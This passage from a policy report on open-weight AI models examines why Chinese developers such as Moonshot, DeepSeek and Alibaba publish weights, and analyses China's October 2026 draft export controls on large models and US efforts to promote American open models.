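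Because these controls are missing, Tse and colleagues want a wider safety margin for open models. They would judge a model by its capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could absorb the harm, and they would set a lower warning level for open models than for closed ones. Treating the two alike would then mean giving them the same tests but different pass marks. Critics such as Sacks would point out that this burdens open developers more, but the extra burden reflects their more limited control over a model after release.

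A test also needs consequences, and MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail. He compares the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban to the same objection to gun laws. He notes that American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud companies that most users rely on. Enforcing a ban there would deter casual criminals, but not a group like Vapor Panda. For foreign developers and servers, he relies on cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers. He also suggests requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States, to give Chinese companies a reason to take part.

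## Why do Chinese companies and officials favour open weights?

The disadvantage argument assumes that China will keep supplying strong open models if democracies stop. Whether it does depends on why Chinese developers publish weights. They do so largely because they lack the chips and customer trust needed to sell a closed model worldwide. The government backed open-source software long before it had AI models to share, and since 2025 it has presented the companies' models as something China offers poorer countries.

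### Too few chips, too little trust

Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, began with a closed model. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations.

Kimi K3 shows what Moonshot gains from open weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than its open rivals; The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Moonshot's own K2 at 1 trillion. Within days Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because demand was "close to the limits of our current capacity", as The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reported. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech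 rivalry*, linked the pause to China's difficulty in getting AI chips.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which let other companies serve the model on their own chips. DeepSeek had been through something similar in February 2025, when it stopped taking new payments for its API because its servers were full. By then, Microsoft and Amazon were offering its R1 model on their clouds.

A developer that is short of chips loses less revenue by publishing its weights. Suppose 1,000 customers would each pay $1 to use a model. If the developer has chips to serve only 400 of them, it earns $400 whether or not it publishes the weights, and publishing lets other hosts serve the remaining 600. If it could serve all 1,000, it would earn $1,000 by keeping the weights closed, but only $500 if publishing them led half the customers to choose another host.

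| Release | Chips for 400 customers | Chips for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $400 | $1,000 |
| Open, with a free licence | $400 | $500 |
| Open, with 30% of other hosts' sales | $580 | $650 |

A developer that is short of chips loses nothing by publishing its weights, because it could not have served the extra customers itself, and it gains if it can charge other companies for hosting the model. A developer with plenty of chips would lose a lot of business to those hosts. If this is a large part of the Chinese companies' reasoning, they will become less open as they get more computing power.

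Some foreign customers would never send their data to a Chinese company, even if it had enough chips to serve them. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app, and Australia banned its products from government devices. Open weights let customers run the same model in an American data centre without sending data to China. They also let foreigners change what they dislike about a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. An open model could still have undiscovered flaws, but a closed Chinese model would have offered sceptical customers much less reassurance.

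### Price and reputation

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial account in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business, and said that a closed model protects its owner only temporarily because competitors catch up. He saw a team that keeps learning as the lasting advantage, and said that publishing helps to attract one. Liang was able to take this view because his hedge fund paid for the research.

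DeepSeek also competed on price. In May 2024 it offered its V2 model for 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, and later that month Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97%. At its release in January 2025, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, the model R1 most resembled. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that openness itself limited the price. Because anyone could serve R1, the cost of renting chips capped what a host could charge. This limit helps a company that wants to take customers from an expensive American rival, even if its own profit is thin.

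Alibaba has a different reason to publish, because it is China's largest cloud company. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from what people do with it. Alibaba can likewise give Qwen away and rent out the servers that run it. But according to Interconnected, Alibaba has also tried offering the most advanced Qwen only through its own cloud. When it promised in July 2026 to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, the competitor to K3, The Decoder noted that this would be the first time in a while.

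### What openness costs

In March 2025 DeepSeek published its estimated revenue and costs for one day of running its models. At its list prices it would have earned $562,027, and renting the chips would have cost $87,072. Its actual revenue was much lower, because its app was free and it gave discounts, and the costs left out research and training. Even so, an open developer may be able to make money by serving its own model efficiently, but R1's MIT licence gave DeepSeek no share of what Microsoft, Amazon or anyone else earned from the model.

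Moonshot has tried to earn money from other companies' use of its open models. Its July 2025 licence for K2 only required the biggest commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence goes further, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A company that sells access to models, and whose group has taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Other companies can still run K3 internally without paying. Moonshot then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting the model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. A report carried by Euronext says some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

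K3's size helps Moonshot. Analysts cited in that report expect few customers to run the model on their own machines, so most will pay a host, and Moonshot can charge the host. The ceiling that held down R1's price had little visible effect on K3's price at first. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter offered K3, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price is almost seven times R1's at launch.

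Moonshot's revenue has still grown quickly. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the figure passed $100 million in March. By the autumn it was $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, which cited people familiar with the matter. Annual recurring revenue projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, so Moonshot had not yet earned that much. Nobody can say how much more it would have earned with K3 closed. Its one experience with a closed model was discouraging, but K3 is a far better product and Moonshot is now famous.

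The new licence also carries a political risk. Interconnected reports that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might treat a plain download of weights as exempt "information" that the government cannot easily prohibit. But a revenue-sharing contract is an ordinary business deal, which sanctions could forbid. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*.

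### The aims Beijing states

Chinese officials give several reasons for supporting open source, and the oldest is self-reliance. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, encouraged companies to open their software code and hardware designs and promised better legal rules for open source. The government adopted it two years after American sanctions cut the phone maker Huawei off from Google's apps. The plan was about software in general, not model weights.

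The State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed open-source AI in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, a guideline on spreading AI through the economy. It called for communities that share models, tools and datasets, and for open-source projects with international influence. It also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' achievements. One practical reason for this support is that developers who have downloaded a model such as Qwen cannot lose access to it the way users in China lost access to OpenAI's API in July 2024.

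A second aim is influence over international rules. At a conference in July 2025, the Chinese government issued its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as a possible "international public good" and supports cross-border open-source communities. China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. China Daily reported then that the organisation was meant to align countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to work gradually towards international standards.

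Officials speak most often about helping poorer countries. In his July 2026 keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and help the Global South to avoid a "new historical injustice" (Xi 2026). He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism aimed at Washington, though he did not name it. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over the next five years, along with AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

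Those promises do not commit China to keep publishing weights. Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* noted that Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. In October, Beijing proposed licences for exporting them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to create WAICO on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony and eight joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. These countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Iran. No G7 or EU country joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against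 cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

WAICO, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, is supposed to work on training and joint research, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations. As part of the matching role, members are to build shared open-source ecosystems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and praised China's open models as useful experience for other countries, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

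The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries. China can easily meet the request for models, since its companies already give them away. Computing power is harder to provide, because China doesn't have enough for its own companies.

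### The aim that Americans suspect

Chinese officials describe open weights as generosity, while American officials tend to see them as a source of dependence. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that an evaluation of DeepSeek showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His warning concerns the effect of using Chinese models and is not evidence that Beijing encourages open weights to make foreigners rely on them. The Chinese documents above do not state such an aim.

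There is some reason to suspect it, though. In a 2020 speech later published in the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi*, Xi said that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could retaliate if foreigners cut off its supplies. He was talking about industry, not AI. But according to ChinaTalk, China's list of export-controlled technologies has in recent years consisted largely of those for which the world depends on China, such as rare-earth processing. AI models are now due to be added to the list.

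Published weights are a strange choice for this purpose, because China cannot take them back. It could, however, withhold the next version or shape the standards around the models. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. The two accounts can both be true, since a government can want to help Kenya and also want Kenya to use Chinese technology. The United States has often combined these aims in its own aid.

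### Did American chip controls push China towards open models?

In June 2026 five researchers at institutions in the United States and Beijing, one of whom also works part-time for Google, published the most detailed test of this idea. They counted forks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to work on it. They looked at the weeks around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, their extension in October 2023 and a further tightening in December 2024.

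The researchers measured how Chinese and American activity changed from the week before each decision, both on projects related to large language models (LLMs) and on other projects. For the LLM projects, they subtracted the American change from the Chinese one to remove anything that affected both countries equally, such as a general surge of interest in AI. They then subtracted the same difference for the other projects to remove anything that made Chinese programmers busier on all projects.

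Weekly forks (copies) per LLM project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase was twelve times as large but still small, at about one additional fork per project every seven weeks, compared with one every 83 weeks in the American group.

The researchers describe the pattern as consistent with a Chinese shift towards open models under pressure, and their design supports little more than that. The weakest part is how they identified Chinese developers. GitHub's records do not reliably give a user's country, so the researchers used the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A rise spread evenly around the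 clock would then look three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one, even if no Chinese developer had done anything new.

Other events also fell close to the four decisions. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out two weeks after the CHIPS Act became law. The Chinese company Zhipu released a new open model ten days after the October 2023 controls, and DeepSeek published V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 ones. Such releases attract forks, and the new controls can't have prompted the releases because the companies had been working on them for months. Many programmers were away the week before the October 2022 controls, which was China's National Day holiday. The second subtraction should remove most of the holiday effect, but it can't remove the effect of a popular new model. The CHIPS Act is a poor example of an export control, since it mostly subsidised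 American factories.

Forks also don't measure companies' decisions to publish, since a student in Wuhan who forks the code for Meta's Llama adds to the Chinese total. The result therefore suggests that people in the time zones counted as Chinese worked more with open AI projects, many of which may have been American. It does not show that Alibaba or DeepSeek published weights because of the chip controls.

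The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of research papers for five families of open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that the Chinese ones had spread widely. Whether developers built more on Qwen or Llama varied with model size. On one leaderboard, 207 models were built on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 55 on the Llama model of the same size. For slightly larger base models, 287 were built on Llama and 33 on Qwen.

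Chinese models were almost absent from American patents, even though researchers at American companies mentioned them in papers. The researchers who made this comparison conclude that the models matter more to American business than patents suggest. They may be right, but a paper can mention Qwen just because it tests the model. Patents are also a slow measure, because American applications normally become public 18 months after filing. One filed when R1 appeared would have become public in mid-2026. Applicants may also omit a model's name, especially if the model is Chinese.

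### Habit or strategy?

Chinese companies seem to have copied whatever worked for a competitor. If Beijing had ordered them to publish their weights, their behaviour would have been more uniform. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind, and Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 model only in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba went back and forth between open and closed releases.

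The government had already named open source as a basic principle in its 2017 national AI plan, years before DeepSeek existed, and that made publishing a safe choice for a private company. After R1 was released in January 2025, China had open models that foreigners wanted, and the "AI Plus" opinions, the global action plan and WAICO all followed. By July 2026 the state news agency was advertising more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Xinhua, 2026). Open release was probably a company habit that suited an existing policy and that the state then adopted for its diplomacy.

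The companies and the state could therefore stop favouring open weights for different reasons. A company might close its best model once it has enough chips and trust abroad to sell access itself, and Moonshot's K3 licence is a step in that direction. The state might object when a model becomes too valuable or too dangerous to give away, even if the company still wants to publish it.

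## Why does China want to license exports of its strongest models?

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 that exporters of the strongest Chinese models, including their weights, should need a licence. The Ministry of Commerce presents the draft as a way to keep AI safe while leaving open source alone. Its details suggest it is also meant to let officials see and veto private transfers of Chinese AI technology to foreigners.

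### What the draft covers

Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the government has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern solar panels and biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

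The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if the AI reaches set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover powerful AI agents for use in those systems, models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data, and some tools for detecting AI-generated fakes. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the licence requirements cover core technology for large models, agents, chip designs, software that finds security flaws, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. Some translation technology for China's minority languages would also need a licence.

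These bans and licence requirements were not yet in force in early December. The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal. The previous revision took about six months. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the ministry published that draft on 2 January 2025 and brought the changes into force that July. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in late April 2027.

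### Three tests for a large model

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of any large model that reaches 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten at the time of export. Core technology means the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making the model train or run faster.

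No publicly known Chinese model currently reaches the compute threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates, ChinaTalk found that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations as of 20 October, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

Chinese models can be this large and take so little compute to train because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. Going by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so this model would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters every time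 would reach it after about 7 trillion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a Chinese developer can build a very large mixture-of-experts model without coming near the threshold.

The size test is easier to avoid because developers choose how many parameters a model has and could stop at 1.9 trillion. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed the threshold, but both companies now have a reason to stay just under it.

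The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency as possible grounds for ranking but does not specify whose rankings count. Leaderboards often disagree, so a developer may not know whether its model qualifies. A fairly weak model could qualify because it trains efficiently or has many users. A model could also drop out of the top ten while its developer waited, since only its ranking at the time of export counts. By contrast, a model with two trillion parameters would stay under control, however old it was, until the ministries changed the threshold. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue but has not set a schedule.

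### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft also classifies models by their training data. Chinese law calls data that bear on national security or the lifelines of the economy "core data", and calls a less sensitive category "important data". The draft would ban the export of a model that a company trained on core data and then offered as a service. It would require a licence if the company had used important data.

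Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this test could apply even if the data never left China, because a developer that sends weights abroad also sends whatever the model learned. The draft makes an exception if important data are no more than 0.1% of the total, the developer has taken security measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data have not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. If the percentage refers to training tokens, the training data for a 20-trillion-token model could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. A second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Neither exception would exempt a model that meets any of the other three tests.

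### What a company could still do freely

The AI controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Nobody would need a licence to pass on the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, but Moonshot's unpublished training code would still count as core technology.

The ministry told journalists on the day of the announcement that new open-source releases of restricted AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, so companies could "basically" export as soon as they filed (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson also said that providing a restricted model through an API, app or website does not count as an export, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. Installing a restricted model abroad does count, but an automatic licence could cover a company that installs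 it on its own cloud servers there.

The draft would make it easier for a Chinese developer to publish a model's weights than to sell a private copy to one foreign customer. Suppose a Brazilian bank wants a new Chinese model with three trillion parameters. It could use the developer's API, and the developer would need no licence. The developer could also run the model on its own servers in Singapore, probably with an automatic licence. If the bank wanted a private copy on its own machines, the developer would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. But if the developer published the weights, it would get an automatic licence and the bank could download them the next day.

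The automatic licence applies only to restricted technology, so a company could not use it to publish a model trained on core data or one that falls under the ban on malicious code. Officials have also not defined "open source". Under a strict definition, few of the famous Chinese releases would qualify, because most are only open-weight. Officials probably will not adopt a strict definition, since state media have called releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax "open source".

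ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to release models quickly. A company that publishes a very large model before the final catalogue takes effect avoids needing a licence that may not be fully automatic.

### The duty to register

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports it had begun but not completed by 16 October. This applies to selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreigner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

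Registration is separate from applying for a licence, and it does not mean that officials have assessed the export. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such an interim system. The registration form asks for the recipient, the end use, the secrecy grade and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests the last question may be aimed at open release, which involves no buyer to sign a contract. Officials will therefore know much more about how Chinese AI leaves the country when they write the final rules.

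On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval, which slightly overstates a registration. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported that MiniMax confirmed registering some recent and forthcoming models. But the Brazilian magazine Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) pointed out that the CCTV-linked account did not identify the models or destinations.

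DeepSeek and MiniMax got through the new procedure in six days at most. This is good evidence that officials did not intend registration to block open releases. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because neither company made any of the four models that exceed two trillion parameters. The two companies may have registered because of a high ranking, because of some other listed technology, or to be safe.

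### Safety, secrets and the sale of Manus

The ministry gives safety as its first reason. It says that AI that writes malicious code could attack critical infrastructure or weapons systems, and could fall into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities", in the English version published by Global Times, a state newspaper. Its second reason is to encourage open source. The ministry also calls the revision routine, notes that all the major economies control exports, and says the revision is not aimed at any particular country.

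The safety reason explains the ban on malicious code well, but it doesn't explain why a private copy for one bank should face more scrutiny than a publication that gives the same weights to every hacker. An official worried mainly about misuse would scrutinize publication more, since a bank is easier to identify and sue than a hacker.

A second explanation is that China now has technology worth protecting. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports its own, so it needs to stop core technology from leaving the country. This explains the controls on chip designs, training methods and unpublished weights. But publishing a model gives away its weights and architecture, so protecting secrets does not explain why China treats open release leniently either.

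Beijing may have been most concerned about deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that made AI agents and had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* reports that the Ministry of Commerce responded to questions about the deal by saying that companies had to follow Chinese law. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal.

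According to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*, the agency looked beyond the Singapore address and considered where engineers had developed the technology and how it had left the original Chinese company. But Chambers' *offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the meta manus transaction* notes that the published decision referred to the Manus "project" without specifying which companies, technologies or staff it meant. Announcement 48 would give such cases a clearer legal basis. A start-up whose technology was on the list would need permission to hand control of it to a foreigner, even if the start-up had moved to Singapore first.

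Beijing has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. China then added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system. Listing AI models would give officials similar power over future deals, and companies would take that power into account even if officials rarely used it.

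The easy treatment of open release may also result from bargaining. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported in July that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options at that point ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reported that two Chinese lawyers had compared the October text with a draft from a few months earlier and said it reflected several of the companies' concerns. That account comes through the same CCTV-linked channel, which had an interest in showing that the government listens. Still, it would explain why a draft about protecting technology barely restricts open release, the widest route out of China.

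### The American and Chinese designs

The table compares the draft with the two American controls on models, both of which Washington has since dropped.

| What the developer does | US rule, January 2025 | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | no licence | did not arise, as both models were closed | automatic licence |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer | licence, with refusal likely outside 18 allies | licence | licence |
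| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | no licence for most American and allied companies that met security rules | licence | licence, possibly automatic |
| Lets foreigners use it through an API | no licence | licence | no licence |

The Chinese draft is much closer to the 2025 US rule than to the June letter. Both the draft and the 2025 rule protect unpublished weights and let foreigners use the model remotely, whereas the June letter restricts remote use. The draft differs from the 2025 rule in requiring developers to get a licence before they publish weights, a decision the US rule left to them. This difference will be small in practice if the automatic licence works as the ministry has promised.

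The CCTV-linked account contrasted the draft with American "blockades" and wrote that China was not following that path. The contrast is fair for the June letter, which cut off paying customers overnight. But by December, American developers could publish any model without a licence, while Chinese developers already had to register some releases and might soon need a licence for them.

The 2025 American rule exempted a closed model from control once an open model was about as good. The Chinese draft has no such exemption, so a Chinese model with two trillion parameters would need an export licence even if anyone could download a better American one.

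Both designs favour partner countries. The 2025 rule favoured 18 allies, and the Chinese ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of WAICO, its new AI cooperation organisation, when the exports are for training, sharing technology or writing common rules. The ministry has not explained what the extra support would be.

### What companies did next

In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Chinese companies had changed how they release models. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

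The draft gives companies a reason to weaken their models' hacking abilities. A model that fell under the ban on malicious code could not get any licence, so weakening it would keep publication possible. The releases came soon after the draft, but leading companies could still have acted for this reason, because the government had been consulting them for months.

But there were other reasons, including the risk of hacking. Vapor Panda's attacks with DeepSeek's models had come to light in late October, and in early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. American companies were already restricting their best hacking models. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave as a reason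 that the cyber abilities of models would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

The draft does not explain well why Alibaba kept the weights private. Doing so avoids the licence, because the draft does not count API access as an export. But the licence would have been automatic, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had just registered quickly. Alibaba also has a commercial motive, because it runs a cloud business. It may have worried that officials would treat its largest model differently from DeepSeek's, but there is no public evidence of this.

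### Can democracies count on Chinese open models?

Announcement 48 made open release the easiest way to send a restricted model abroad in full, and the first companies to register released their models. Beijing did not shut down open weights in 2026, so the announcement doesn't refute the disadvantage argument's assumption that Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models whatever democracies do.

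Until October, a Chinese developer could decide for itself whether to publish a model of any size. Under the final rules, it would need the state's permission to publish the largest and highest-ranked models, which matter most to the argument. An official could refuse a single release, or the ministry could stop issuing automatic licences, without any new law. Whether China keeps supplying the best open models therefore now depends partly on Chinese policy.

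That policy may also depend on what democracies do. If American companies stopped releasing open models, Chinese ones would have less competition, and Beijing might see more reason to spread them. It might equally decide that the world's best open models had become too valuable to give away. The TikTok case shows that Beijing will change the catalogue in response to Washington, but that dispute concerned one company and gives little idea of what Beijing would do here.

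If China did close its best models, a Western ban on publication would leave less of the field to China. The Chinese army would be no weaker, since it could still use the unpublished models. People who rely on downloads, such as the defenders at Hugging Face, would lose access.

The October registrations left open how far the automatic licence can be trusted. A better test will come when a developer asks to publish a new model with more than two trillion parameters after the final catalogue takes effect.

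## What does the US government want from open models?

The US government wants people everywhere to build on American open models and American companies to rely less on Chinese ones. Rogin and Frankel wrote in August 2026, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, that most officials saw the spread of Chinese open models as a threat but disagreed about what to do. By early December the government had taken a few small steps to promote American models. Its main limit on Chinese models was to keep DeepSeek's off government computers.

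### Spreading American models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, gives several domestic reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them on data they cannot send to a closed provider, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America should have leading open models "founded on American values". This is the disadvantage argument's claim about influence, stated as official policy. The plan also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so concern about Chinese models was part of the policy from the start.

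On 5 August 2025, after OpenAI released two open-weight models, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Washington policymakers had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier and that the Trump administration had "changed course". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* took the post as a sign that the government opposed export controls on open weights. The change was smaller than Kratsios implied, because NTIA had already advised against restrictions in July 2024. He also wrote that American companies were leading, but few people would have said that about open models a year later.

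The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the American company Arcee. The department asked universities, companies and laboratories for scientific text, code, worked examples and tests, and offered contributors credit in the technical report and early access for evaluation. The first round of applications closed after a week, and further rounds are expected every three months. Such models could be useful in materials science or fusion research, but a company that wants a cheap model to answer customers' emails will probably choose a different one.

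The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models and to develop policies that encourage adoption. According to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), Commerce would also have to assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries" and publish a comparison of those models with American open models on cost, performance and adoption. As he describes it, the bill would bind only the Commerce Department.

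A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still with the full Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that even the AI bills that had cleared committee had not reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

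### How good the American models are

Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam among the main American open models. Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI, Arcee and the Allen Institute for AI have published others. None of them matches the best Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an independent ranking in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Rogin and Frankel report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer, three points behind the best closed American model. The previous open leader, also Chinese, scored 51. Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, a seventh as many as K3.

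American companies make the best closed models, so they can clearly train strong ones, but they have less reason to give them away. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money because investors doubt that free weights will make money. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so developers cannot plan around the next one. It also notes that the leading laboratories keep even old models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

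Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars, payable only on delivery, to American laboratories that publish models meeting set standards of performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.

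Either plan would have to produce releases quickly. If Chinese open models trail the best closed American ones by four to eight months, a lab that waits a year to publish a model will release something worse than a free Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to their owners' business.

### The ban that officials considered

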